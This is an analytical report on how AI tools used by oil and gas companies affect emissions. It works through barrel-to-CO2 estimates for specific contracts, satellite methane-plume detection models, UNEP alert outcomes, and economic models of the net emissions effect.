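The 50,000 barrels a day that ExxonMobil and Microsoft projected for XTO Energy is a much smaller figure, but it is the one that critics have most often converted into emissions. The simplest calculation uses the EPA factor for crude oil:

50,000 barrels × 365 days × 0.43 tonnes = 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year

This estimate is right only if XTO reaches the full target, all of the output is oil, customers burn all of it, and none of it replaces other oil. Most published figures are lower because each relaxes one of these assumptions, though not always the same one.

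Chris Adams's worked calculation on Nextjournal, *What's the carbon footprint of that oil and gas AI contract?*, counts only the 81% of a barrel that becomes petrol, diesel or jet fuel, and arrives at 6.4 million tonnes. Adams notes that the 81% leaves out shipping fuel, so the true share is higher. Roussilhe and colleagues reached 6.7 million tonnes by allowing for downtime.

Stand.earth's *Microsoft’s Application of AI to Accelerate Oil & Gas Expansion* (2024) gives a figure of 6.8 million tonnes of CO2 without showing the calculation. The figure most likely comes from Greenpeace's earlier work, which split the 50,000 barrels a day into gas and 43,000 barrels of liquids. Multiplying 43,000 barrels by 365 days and 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel gives 6.75 million tonnes. Stand.earth also compares its figure to burning 84 billion pounds of coal, but that much coal would release about eleven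 times as much CO2.

Greenpeace itself published a figure of 3.4 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, because it assumed that each additional barrel raises world consumption by only about half a barrel. Grist reported this as 3.4 million tons of "carbon", but that much carbon would produce 3.7 times as much CO2.

| Source | Million tonnes a year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest case | 7.8 | All oil, all burned |
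| Stand.earth | 6.8 | Probably liquids only |
| Roussilhe and colleagues | 6.7 | Allows for downtime |
| Nextjournal | 6.4 | Counts 81% of each barrel |
| Greenpeace | 3.4 | Liquids only, half of them additional |

The split between oil and gas has a modest effect on the total. With Greenpeace's split, the total would be 7.5 million tonnes. If all of the output were gas, it would be about 5.7 million, using the EPA-based figure of 0.31 tonnes for the same energy.

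The weakest assumption is that the technology would cause all the additional output. JPT's *ExxonMobil Plans to Triple Permian Output* shows that the company set its goal of 600,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 about a year before it announced the Microsoft partnership. If ExxonMobil would have reached that goal anyway by drilling more wells, the software may have made those barrels cheaper to produce without adding 50,000 a day. ExxonMobil warned that results could differ.

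Even Greenpeace (2020), a critic of these contracts, acknowledges that it is difficult to isolate the effect of cloud computing and AI on production. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech’s eco-pledges aren’t slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019) raises the possibility that technology companies were overstating their role. The 7.8 million tonnes is therefore best read as the upper end of what burning the target volume would emit.

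### The 400,000 barrels at Tengiz

A larger figure, 400,000 barrels a day, is cited in connection with Microsoft's work for Chevron. It comes from a Logic magazine article by a Microsoft engineer using the name Zero Cool. An episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us on technology and oil companies identifies the engineer as JS Tan. Microsoft sent Tan to Kazakhstan to run a workshop for Tengizchevroil, the Chevron-led company that operates the Tengiz field. The team there was assigned to raise output by that amount, from 600,000 to 1 million barrels a day.

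The 400,000 barrels are the planned growth of the whole field. Nextjournal converts them to about 51 million tonnes of CO2 a year, but warns that Microsoft's share is a judgement call. Very little of it can be safely attributed to software, because Tengizchevroil was also carrying out an expansion that ChemXplore's *Tengizchevroil (TCO) Digital Transformation Drives Safer, Sustainable Production* describes as the largest capital project in Kazakhstan. Tan's article is evidence that Microsoft offered its tools to people whose job was to raise production. Fabiani (2019), in *Microsoft employee reveals worrying information about the company's partnership with Chevron*, adds that the tools included computer vision for interpreting seismic images.

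The figure is also easy to confuse with ExxonMobil's planned increase in Permian output, from 190,000 to 600,000 barrels a day, which is almost the same size.

### Why these figures can't be added together

The estimates differ in size and in what they count. The table also includes a 2015 forecast by BP, cited in *Enhancing IEA Efforts on Digitalization* (Ben Naceur, 2017).

| Estimate | Quantity | Change | Technology |
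|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | Recoverable conventional oil | +470 to over 1,000 billion barrels | Established methods, with AI to compare fields |
| Goldman Sachs, from Kitco | US shale reserves, broadly defined | +10 to 30 billion barrels | AI |
| IEA, 2017 | Technically recoverable oil and gas | About +5% | All digital technology |
| IEA, 2025 | Cost of a new deepwater project | Up to −10% | AI |
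| BP, from Ben Naceur | Oil and gas production by 2050 | +4% | All digital technology |
| ExxonMobil | Daily production in 2025 | Up to +50,000 barrels of oil equivalent | Cloud, machine learning and sensors |

Adding the first three rows would count some oil twice. The IEA's 2017 total covers the whole world, so it includes the conventional fields in Wood Mackenzie's study and the shale in Goldman's.

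Resource estimates also measure a total amount of oil, rather than the rate at which it is produced. XTO's 50,000 barrels a day, if sustained for 20 years, would total 365 million barrels, less than a twenty-fifth of Goldman's lowest figure. Production can also change sharply without changing the amount of oil in the ground. Goldman Sachs' *How the US-Iran deal could affect oil prices* puts the production lost in the 2026 Middle East conflict, which left that amount unchanged, at roughly 14% of the world total.

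A large resource may also stay in the ground because nobody can profit from it. Companies have found almost 2 trillion barrels in fields they have never developed, and Wood Mackenzie considers barely 10% of this commercially viable. The IEA warned in 2017 that the world's oil and gas resources may exceed what people will ever use.

Emissions depend on how much oil companies produce and sell, which could be a small part of any of these totals. If a quarter of Wood Mackenzie's 470 billion barrels proved profitable, and companies produced half of that by 2050, they would extract about 59 billion barrels. Burning them would release 25 billion tonnes of CO2, about 6% of the 430 billion tonnes in the headlines but still equal to about eight months of the world's energy emissions at the 2024 rate.

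## Measured and projected emissions savings from AI

AI can lower emissions from oil and gas by finding methane leaks, keeping flares lit and reducing the fuel that compressors and turbines burn. In the rest of the economy, it may help power grids, factories and vehicles waste less energy. The most reliable evidence comes from measurements at one site before and after a change. Savings inferred from satellite detections are less certain because they depend on an estimate of how long a leak would otherwise have lasted. Projections that assume wide adoption are the least certain. The claimed savings get larger as the evidence gets weaker, from thousands of tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year at single sites to roughly ten million for leaks found by satellite and billions for the projections.

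### How a model finds a methane plume

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, measures the sunlight reflected from the ground in 285 wavelength bands for each 60-metre square. Where methane hangs over a square, the bands that it absorbs are slightly darker than they should be. The usual way to pick out this faint signal is a matched filter:

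methane = tᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / tᵀC⁻¹t

Here x is the list of 285 brightness values for one square, μ is the background average, and t is the change that one unit of methane would cause. C describes how much the background normally varies in each band and how the bands vary together, so the filter gives less weight to unreliable bands. The filter produces a map of apparent methane, but solar panels, roads and some minerals also show up on it because they absorb similar wavelengths.

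A neural network can use shape as well as colour. A real plume starts at a point and spreads downwind, while a road is long and thin. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, describe the detector that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses. A U-Net, the design that geophysicists use to mark faults, takes the matched-filter map and an ordinary colour image and marks the squares that belong to a plume. UNEP runs five copies, trained from different random starting points, and averages their answers. The copies tend to agree on real plumes and disagree about unfamiliar terrain, so averaging removes many mistakes. The team tested the methods on 200 full EMIT scenes containing 311 known plumes:

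| Method | Plumes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a fixed threshold | 225 | 79,273 |
| One network (average of five) | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 1,501 |

The combined networks found slightly fewer plumes than the plain filter but produced 98% fewer false alarms. They still produced about seven false alarms for every real plume, because nearly all of the Earth's surface has no plume over it. Most ground flagged by a prospectivity map is barren for the same reason, since mineral deposits are also rare.

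Once analysts have outlined a plume, they can estimate the leak rate by multiplying the mass of methane in it by the wind speed and dividing by the plume's length. For example, if a plume is 2 kilometres long and contains 500 kilograms of methane, and the wind speed is 3 metres a second, the estimated leak rate is 0.75 kilograms a second, or 2,700 kilograms an hour. If the true wind speed was 30% lower, the true leak rate was also 30% lower.

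### Detection limits and false alarms

A newer detector from Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analyzes all 285 bands directly, without a matched filter. Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) trained it on 3.6 million simulated plumes added to real EMIT images, as described in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*. In tests on other simulated plumes, it found 33% of the weakest, which correspond to leaks of 125–250 kilograms an hour in a light wind, and 93% of the strongest, at 4,000–8,000 kilograms an hour. The detection rate therefore falls gradually as leaks get smaller, and the model may need several satellite passes to detect a leak near the bottom of the range.

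On real images, the model found 84% of the 1,689 plumes that NASA's analysts had marked by hand. It also found five of seven plumes that researchers had released on purpose. This is a stronger test because the researchers knew the gas was there, but the sample is very small. A third of the model's detections did not match any plume on NASA's list. Some of these are probably weak plumes that the analysts missed or left out as uncertain, and others are false alarms.

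To estimate the number of false alarms, Batchu and colleagues ran the model on 20,000 scenes where NASA expected few plumes. It made 1,513 detections. A separate check of the light spectrum supported 355 of them, leaving 1,158 unconfirmed, or about one for every 17 scenes. The rate in the UNEP test was much higher, at about seven per scene, but the two aren't directly comparable because Batchu and colleagues kept only detections that the model repeated in at least 13 of 16 overlapping passes over the same ground, and more than half of the UNEP scenes contained plumes.

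Current satellites cannot detect methane leaks much smaller than about 100 kilograms an hour. A steady leak of that size releases 876 tonnes of methane a year, or about 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A field may have many smaller leaks, which companies have to find with ground sensors, aircraft or handheld cameras. MethaneSAT, launched in March 2024, was designed to help fill this gap by measuring the combined emissions of whole oil and gas regions, but its operators lost contact with it on 20 June 2025. EDF, the environmental group behind the mission, reported in *MethaneSAT Loses Contact with Satellite* that the satellite had lost power and was probably not recoverable.

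### From alert to repair

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) notifies governments and companies of methane plumes detected by satellite. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes the steps. Satellites with a wide view identify regions with high methane levels, and higher-resolution instruments then locate individual sources. An AI model scans every new image, and at least two experts check each plume it flags. Analysts match the plume to a facility and its likely operator, then alert the government, usually within a week. The government is supposed to contact the operator, who investigates, repairs the fault and reports back. For the most urgent cases, the IEA recommends finishing all of this within 30 days.

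AI has clearly made detecting methane emissions faster. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), analysts can now process 12 to 15 times more data, and AI flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before an expert looked at them. Růžička and colleagues report that in 11 months their detector helped analysts verify 2,851 plumes, including those from coal mines and landfills, and that UNEP sent notifications about 834 of them. Analysts also found 1,076 plumes that the detector had missed, mostly weaker ones, and rejected about 28,700 false alarms. Nearly 113,000 of the detector's proposals were still waiting for review.

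The bigger bottleneck is acting on methane alerts. The share of alerts that received a response rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*, and UNEP (2026) put it at 13% in June 2026. UNEP wants countries to reach 80% by 2030. A response requires only that someone investigate and report back, not that they make a repair.

Response rates to methane alerts vary widely between countries. Baker (2026), in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, reports that UNEP alerted the United States to 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and that the US response rate was 2%. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered every alert. The IEA found that countries with a designated contact for the alerts responded for nearly a third of sources, compared with 2% in countries without one. Appointing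 a contact is an obvious and cheap improvement, although governments that did so were probably already more willing to act.

Few alerts lead to a confirmed repair. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that UNEP had notified governments and companies about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources, received explanations for just over 170 and counted nearly 25 as fixed. The number of repairs is low partly because most of the satellite-detected plumes that operators explained came from short, permitted events such as planned venting or emergency releases, which ended before anyone could repair anything. Other sources needed expensive work that takes months or years. The number of fixed sources has since risen to 46, in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate*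 (2026).

### How much methane the repairs saved

UNEP's headline figures overstate the savings that anyone has measured. UNRIC compares the benefit of the repairs to removing the annual emissions of almost 24 million cars, based on an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane. According to Baker, 41 sources released that methane between early 2023 and the time they stopped, so the repairs did not prevent those emissions. The saving is the methane the sources would have released afterwards, which nobody can observe.

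The comparison with cars also uses methane's warming effect over 20 years, which is about 80 times that of CO2. With the 100-year factor of 28 that the EPA uses, the figure would be about 8 million cars. Both factors are legitimate, and the 20-year factor is useful for judging how quickly a measure slows warming, but 20-year and 100-year figures aren't directly comparable.

The past emissions can still give a rough idea of the saving. Spread over a little more than three years, 1.2 million tonnes of methane is nearly 400,000 tonnes a year, or about 10 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. UNEP's *Curbing greenhouse gas emissions* reports that alerts in 2025 led to the repair of at least 19 leaks that had together released 1,200 tonnes a day. If all of them had continued without a break, they would have released 438,000 tonnes a year, but this is probably too high because many leaks are intermittent.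 For comparison, the IEA says that satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes of methane from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024.

These repairs can be only partly attributed to AI. Růžička and colleagues describe four cases in detail, but their detector was already in use for only one of them. In Libya, wind had blown out a flare at the Zaggut station, so gas escaped unburned until the operator relit it in June 2025. In Oman, the operator repaired a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of an alert in February 2025, before UNEP deployed the new detector. The team later ran the detector on the old images to confirm that the leaks had stopped. Some sources might also have stopped without an alert. The largest one to stop in early 2026 was a flare in Iraq, where the operators had diverted the gas to a newer facility.

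Despite these doubts, repairing methane leaks is the strongest part of the case for AI. A tonne of methane that escapes has the warming effect of 28 tonnes of CO2, while burning it produces 2.75 tonnes. Capturing and selling the gas therefore cuts its emissions by about 90%, even if all of it adds to world consumption. The UN estimates that existing technology could avoid around 75% of the oil and gas industry's methane emissions, often at low or negative cost. However, Energy Connects reports that efforts to limit methane have so far had little effect on the global total.

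### Flares, compressors and dry wells

Companies flared about 150 billion cubic metres of gas in 2024, according to the UN. If it were all methane, it would weigh about 100 million tonnes. A flare that burns 95% of its gas releases two and a half times as much methane as one that burns 98%. Raising every flare in the world from 95% to 98% would keep 3 million tonnes of methane out of the air and save about 76 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, after subtracting the CO2 from burning it. Software that adjusts the air or steam supply could help achieve this, but the figure is a potential saving, not a measured one. Ending routine flaring would save much more, but it usually requires pipes and compressors. In Azerbaijan, the operator had to install low-pressure gas lines to capture the gas from two sources.

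For compressors, the clearest field result is the 44% cut in lift gas that Ogden-Swift and Oram reported for five wells. If a 200-kilowatt gas engine compresses the gas and emits 0.6 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, cutting its fuel use by the same 44% would save about 460 tonnes of CO2 a year. The real saving could be much smaller, because some compressors keep running at nearly full power and recirculate the gas that the wells don't need. The same kind of software can also increase fuel use. In the Permian pilot by Croce and colleagues, engineers raised the gas rate more often than they lowered it, because the aim was to produce more oil.

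A company may find large savings without any AI once it measures its equipment properly. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming* (2026) describes how the Australian company Woodside traced 70% of the methane from one facility to three turbines. Changing their minimum operating load could cut methane emissions by 700 tonnes a year, or about 20,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The article does not attribute this to machine learning. If an AI system recommended the same change, the savings should be credited to AI only if engineers would have missed the problem using the same measurements.

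Company-wide claims are larger and harder to check. ADNOC says its AI tools avoided up to 1 million tonnes of CO2 between 2022 and 2023. Like its claim of $500 million in value, this figure combines the results of many tools, so an outsider can't tell how much the software contributed.

Avoiding dry wells saves little CO2 compared with what is released by burning the oil found. An offshore rig that burns 30 tonnes of diesel a day and takes 40 days to drill a well emits about 3,800 tonnes of CO2 per well. In the earlier example, better images raised the chance of finding oil from 24% to 29%, which would reduce the average number of wells per discovery from 4.2 to 3.4 and save about 2,800 tonnes. Burning the oil from a small find of 10 million barrels would release 4.3 million tonnes, over a thousand times as much. Drilling fewer dry wells also saves a company a lot of money, and the emissions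 saved matter only if it doesn't use that money to look for more oil.

### Lower intensity and higher totals

In the earlier example of a field that cut its emissions intensity by a quarter, total emissions still rose because output grew by half. The growth in output that exactly cancels a cut in intensity is

g = (I₀ + c) / (I₁ + c) − 1

where I₀ and I₁ are the site emissions per barrel before and after the cut, and c is the CO2 from burning a barrel. Setting c to zero gives the result for site emissions alone. The table starts from 20 kilograms per barrel on site and uses the EPA-based figure of 432 kilograms for burning.

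| Cut in site intensity | Output growth that cancels it, site emissions only | Output growth that cancels it, including burning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 33% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.3% |
| 100% | No limit | 4.6% |

Even a field that eliminated its site emissions would cause more emissions overall if its output grew by 5%. The last column assumes that every additional barrel adds to world consumption. If only half do, the growth that cancels each cut is roughly twice as high, but still small. Many of the production gains in the drilling and gas lift trials were between 2% and 7%, so a tool that makes a field cleaner and raises its output by that much could easily increase total emissions.

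A spokesperson for the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade group, told Axios that the US industry was "continuing to produce more energy while reducing emissions", and credited better technology, stronger operating practices and science-based policy. Companies can cut emissions from their own operations while producing more, especially where they fix large methane leaks. But better operations can't remove the emissions from customers burning the additional oil and gas.

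Claims about operational emissions also depend on good measurements, which much of the industry lacks. The Queenslander reports that 163 companies, accounting for 43% of world oil and gas production, have joined UNEP's methane-reporting programme. They reported 2.5 million tonnes of methane, more than two-thirds of it based on detailed measurements rather than estimates. A fall in a company's reported methane intensity could come from repairs or from a change in how it estimates leaks, and outsiders can't tell which without measurements.

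### The IEA's projection

The largest projected savings come from outside the oil industry. For its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA scales up savings from individual case studies to whole sectors and adjusts for regional differences in digital infrastructure. Under this scenario, light industry, such as electronics manufacturing, would use 8% less energy by 2035. AI could also free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, which would help grids take more wind and solar power.

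The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy and AI* puts the total potential saving at about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, roughly three to four times the emissions it projects for data centres that year. The estimate is cautious in that it leaves out any breakthroughs in areas such as battery or solar materials. However, it optimistically assumes wide adoption, which the IEA does not predict.

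The total also doesn't account for rebound, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If AI cuts a factory's energy use per product by 8%, and lower prices lead customers to buy 3% more, energy use falls by only about 5%. Self-driving cars could have a stronger rebound, since people may travel further when they don't have to drive. The IEA also has no estimate of the additional oil and gas that companies produce by using AI, so it cannot have subtracted the emissions from burning it.

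### Stern and colleagues' projection

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate much larger savings, between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, in three sectors that together cause nearly half of the world's emissions.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | How AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | More output from wind and solar plants, better-run grids |
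| Food | 0.9–3.0 | Faster development and adoption of alternatives to meat and dairy |
| Mobility | 0.5–0.6 | More shared travel and electric cars |

The power estimate assumes that AI can raise the output of wind and solar plants by up to 20%. To avoid 1.8 billion tonnes by replacing fossil power that emits 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, those plants would have to generate an extra 3,000 terawatt-hours a year, one and a half times what all the world's solar panels produced in 2024. A 20% gain would provide that much only if wind and solar output had already grown to 15,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times the 2024 level. Most of that growth would have to come from building more plants. A 20% gain is also ambitious because better forecasts can reduce wasted power but can't increase the amount of sunlight.

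Food accounts for more than half of the upper estimate and is the least certain part of it. AI may well help companies design proteins that taste better and cost less, but the savings require people to change what they eat on a huge scale within a decade, which also depends on habit, farm policy and marketing. The estimate for food ranges from 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the study's low and high totals.

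The two projections can't be added because both include savings in power and transport. Stern and colleagues conclude that their projected savings are larger than the growth in data-centre emissions, which they put at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Alpine objects that this comparison leaves out rebound effects and the additional oil and gas that AI might help companies produce.

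## Economic models of the net effect on emissions

To weigh the extra fuel against the emissions savings, economists must estimate how markets respond to both. If AI helps one company produce more oil, the price falls slightly, so customers buy more and other companies produce less. If AI makes solar power cheaper, some of it replaces coal and gas, and some adds to total energy use. In August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev published one of the first global models to include both effects. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reports that they found a net rise of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. A net rise is plausible, mainly because the world still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels, but its size is much less certain because it depends on gains that oil and gas companies reported themselves.

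### How much an extra barrel adds to consumption

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand for oil and e_s the elasticity of supply, both written as positive numbers. If the price falls by 1%, customers buy e_d% more oil and producers supply e_s% less.

Suppose new software lets a company supply one more barrel at the current price. Nobody wants the barrel at that price, so the price falls until the market balances. In a market of Q barrels, if the price falls by a fraction x, consumption rises by e_d·x·Q and other production falls by e_s·x·Q. Together these changes have to absorb the extra barrel:

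e_d·x·Q + e_s·x·Q = 1

The part that adds to consumption is therefore

e_d·x·Q = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

The rest of the barrel, e_s / (e_s + e_d), is the market displacement.

With illustrative elasticities of 0.3 for demand and 0.5 for supply, each extra barrel adds 0.375 barrels to consumption and displaces 0.625 barrels from other producers. The 50,000 barrels a day that ExxonMobil and Microsoft projected for XTO Energy would lower the price by about 0.06% in a world market of 100 million barrels a day, or 4 cents on a $70 barrel. Customers would buy 18,750 barrels a day more, and other producers would sell 31,250 fewer. Counting only the added consumption reduces the gross estimate of 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year to about 2.9 million. Economists have to calculate such effects because a 4-cent change is too small to detect among the market's daily price movements.

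The formula covers only the barrels that the software adds to supply. If ExxonMobil would have produced 30,000 of the 50,000 barrels anyway by drilling more wells, the estimate drops to 1.2 million tonnes.

### Keystone XL and the choice of elasticities

Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute had applied this reasoning to Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands to the United States. According to Inside Climate News' *Keystone Could Add 400% More CO2 Than State Dept Estimated*, the US State Department's review of the pipeline had not considered that more oil would lower the price and increase consumption. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) added that effect. Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution* gives the main result as 0.6 barrels of extra consumption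 for every extra barrel from the oil sands.

"Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions" (2014) estimated that the pipeline would add between 0 and 110 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. The top of that range was about four times the State Department's highest figure. The bottom is zero because oil companies might have moved the same oil by rail or through other pipelines.

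The energy analyst Michael Levi objected that the model was too simple and that its result depended heavily on the assumed oil price. Lazarus and Erickson replied in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (2014) that a simple model lets critics change the assumptions and see the effect. Their central case used an oil price of about $101. At that price, most of the cheap oil is already in production, so a price change has little effect on supply. At $65 to $75, many more projects are close to breaking even, so supply responds much more strongly. The table applies their elasticities to the XTO target.

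| Elasticities | Supply | Demand | Added consumption per extra barrel | XTO target (million tonnes of CO2 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 2.9 |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $101 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 4.7 |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $65–75 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.5 |

With the higher supply elasticity, added consumption falls by more than two-thirds, but Lazarus and Erickson's estimate for the pipeline only halves, to 54 million tonnes, probably because oil from the oil sands takes more energy to produce than the oil it replaces. Their two results are consistent with emissions of about 0.54 tonnes per oil sands barrel and about 0.45 tonnes per displaced barrel. At those rates, the pipeline running at its capacity of 830,000 barrels a day would add 28 million tonnes a year even if every barrel displaced another. A tool that helps a company produce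 unusually dirty oil can therefore raise emissions without raising consumption, and one that brings unusually clean oil to market can lower them.

The elasticities of supply and demand both grow with time. Within a year, most drivers keep the same car and most companies keep the same wells, but over a decade they can replace them. The share of a barrel that adds to consumption depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities, so it doesn't change if both double.

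Levi also pointed out that the model leaves out producer cartels. OPEC and its partners sometimes restrict output to support the price. If they cut one barrel for each barrel that AI adds elsewhere, consumption doesn't change. But if they keep their output fixed whatever the price, only other producers respond, and displacement is smaller. Suppose the cartel supplies 40% of the world's oil and the remaining producers have a supply elasticity of 0.5. The supply elasticity for the whole market is then 0.3, and half of each extra barrel adds to consumption, which is close to what Greenpeace assumed for XTO. Lazarus and Erickson agreed that nobody can predict cartel behaviour well, and dealt with this by testing a range of supply responses. A cartel can also later sell the oil it holds back, so some of the displacement may only be a delay.

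### The break-even for cleaner production

Suppose that extracting, transporting and refining a barrel release 0.10 tonnes of CO2 on top of the 0.43 from burning it, an illustrative figure that covers more than the site emissions in the earlier examples. A 10% cut in these upstream emissions lowers the total from 0.53 to 0.52 tonnes a barrel. The growth in world consumption that cancels the cut is

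0.53 / 0.52 − 1 = 1.9%

Lower costs alone could cause that much growth. If software cut the cost of every barrel by 10%, producers would respond much as they would to a 10% higher price. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, they would offer 5% more oil at the current price, and consumption would rise by 0.375 of that, or 1.9%. A technology that cut all producers' costs and upstream emissions by 10% each would therefore leave total emissions about the same.

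For a single company that makes the same 10% cut, market displacement raises the break-even to about 5% growth in its own output.

### How the 2026 study works

The formula treats oil as a single market. In reality, cheaper gas may replace coal in a power station, which lowers emissions because gas releases a little over half as much CO2 for the same heat. It may also replace wind power, which raises them. Alpine, Alpine, Geldner and Chepeliev used a general-equilibrium model, which simulates all of these markets together. Such a model works in four steps:

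1. Start from a picture of the world economy in balance, with the amounts that each sector buys from and sells to the others.
2. Impose a productivity shock. With a 10% gain, an oil producer gets 10% more oil from the same labour, equipment and materials, so its cost per barrel falls by about 9%.
3. Search for a new set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market.
4. Add up the CO2 from the fuel that the new economy burns, and compare it with the original total.

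*AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) reports that the team based the shocks on evidence of how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies. A WIRED report republished by Grist adds that the fossil fuel figures came from oil and gas companies' own reports, and that the team applied gains to extraction, refining and power generation. The 64 scenarios combined different gains for fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system. There would be 64 combinations if each of the three had four levels of gain, from none to large.

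When AI improved only the fossil fuel sector, modelled emissions rose by 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes a year, according to the news summary *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*. When renewables improved equally, the net increase was 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, or 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy emissions in 2024.

Some press accounts that compare the results with data centres use the wrong figure. Common Dreams reports that the increase from the fossil fuel gains alone is 3.3 to 13.3 times current data-centre emissions. Axios and Inside Climate News apply roughly the same ratio to the net increase, which is only about 2.6 to 10 times those emissions. The team also put the fossil-only increase at up to eight times the data-centre emissions projected for 2035, which implies a projection of about 0.3 billion tonnes. Stern and colleagues expect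 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which would make the largest fossil-only increase only 1.5 to 6 times data-centre emissions.

### Why renewables would need a larger gain

According to *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing* (Chandrashekar, 2026), AI would have to raise productivity about four to five times as much in renewables as in fossil fuels to keep emissions level. The main reason is that fossil fuels supply over 80% of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuels such as petrol), so the same percentage gain affects far more fossil energy than renewable energy.

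A simple example gives almost the same ratio. Suppose the world uses 100 units of energy: 80 from fossil fuels, 16 from renewables and 4 from nuclear power. All three compete in one market with the elasticities of 0.5 and 0.3.

- If AI lets fossil fuel companies supply 10% more, they offer 8 extra units. These displace 5 units from all sources, of which 4 are fossil. Fossil fuel use rises by 4 units.
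- If AI lets renewable companies supply 10% more, they offer 1.6 extra units. These displace 1 unit from all sources, of which 0.8 is fossil. Fossil fuel use falls by 0.8 units.

Renewables would need a gain five times as large to cancel the increase. The close match with the study is partly coincidence, because real energy sources are not perfect substitutes. But the example shows that the ratio could come almost entirely from the present energy mix, even if AI is no better at finding oil than at running a wind farm. It also suggests that the ratio will fall as renewables grow. With 65 units from fossil fuels and 30 from renewables, the same calculation gives a ratio of about three.

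Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where the fossil fuel gain was zero. This result probably depends on the range of gains the team tested. The largest increase in emissions from fossil fuel gains alone is four times the smallest, which suggests that the largest productivity gain was also about four times the smallest. If the gains for renewables covered a similar range, even the largest of them, combined with the smallest nonzero fossil gain, would fall just short of the break-even ratio. Testing renewable gains six times as large as that fossil gain would probably have produced some scenarios with lower emissions.

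In the study, AI also helps clean energy much less than in some other projections. The gap between the fossil-only and net results is 0.13 to 0.6 billion tonnes a year. Stern and colleagues expect AI to save 1.8 billion tonnes in the power sector alone by 2035, which would offset most of the range for fossil fuels. That estimate is probably too high, and a general-equilibrium model also allows for rebound. Still, much of the disagreement is about how much AI can help renewables, which a better economic model would not resolve.

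### Inputs from industry claims

A company can report a large gain from AI on one task while the productivity of its whole business barely changes. TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) describes a system that the Australian company Woodside uses to plan maintenance. In a test on one platform, the system cut the time to process a model from five days to under two hours, a more than 60-fold speedup. But if such processing accounts for 0.1% of the platform's costs, the productivity gain is at most 0.1%.

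Claims about discoveries are also hard to convert into emissions estimates, for the same reason as Equinor's success rate around Troll. Equinor executive Hege Skryseth said in June 2026 that new seismic technology and AI together had led to 27 discoveries on the Norwegian shelf (Hofmann, 2026, *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*).

Company reports probably exaggerate the gains, for the same reasons that the drilling trials do. If the true fossil fuel gains were half what the study assumed, the fossil-only increase in emissions would also be roughly half as large, at 0.3 to 1.2 billion tonnes. The break-even ratio would hardly change, because it compares equal percentage gains in the two sectors.

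The simple oil formula gives a rough check on the size of the increase. The fossil-only results are 1.6–6.3% of energy emissions. With elasticities of 0.5 and 0.3, consumption rises by about 0.19% for every 1% cut in costs, so the costs of all fossil fuels would have to fall by roughly 8–34% to produce those increases. If both elasticities were twice as high, as they might be over a couple of decades, cuts of 4–17% would be enough. The IEA expects AI to save up to 10% on new deepwater projects, but only if companies adopt it widely. The lower end of the study's range is therefore believable for an industry that adopts AI everywhere, while the upper end requires either much larger savings or a stronger market response.

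### Equal adoption and the date of the estimate

The net result depends on the assumption that AI improves fossil fuels and renewables at about the same pace. The team argues that this assumption may favour renewables, because oil companies can use AI at existing fields right away, whereas clean energy also needs new plants, power lines and storage. That argument is fair for companies that already use AI, but many of the countries with the most oil have limited access to technology, and Rystad Energy puts the slowest adopters almost a decade behind the leaders. Software can also improve sensors, maintenance and forecasts at existing wind farms.

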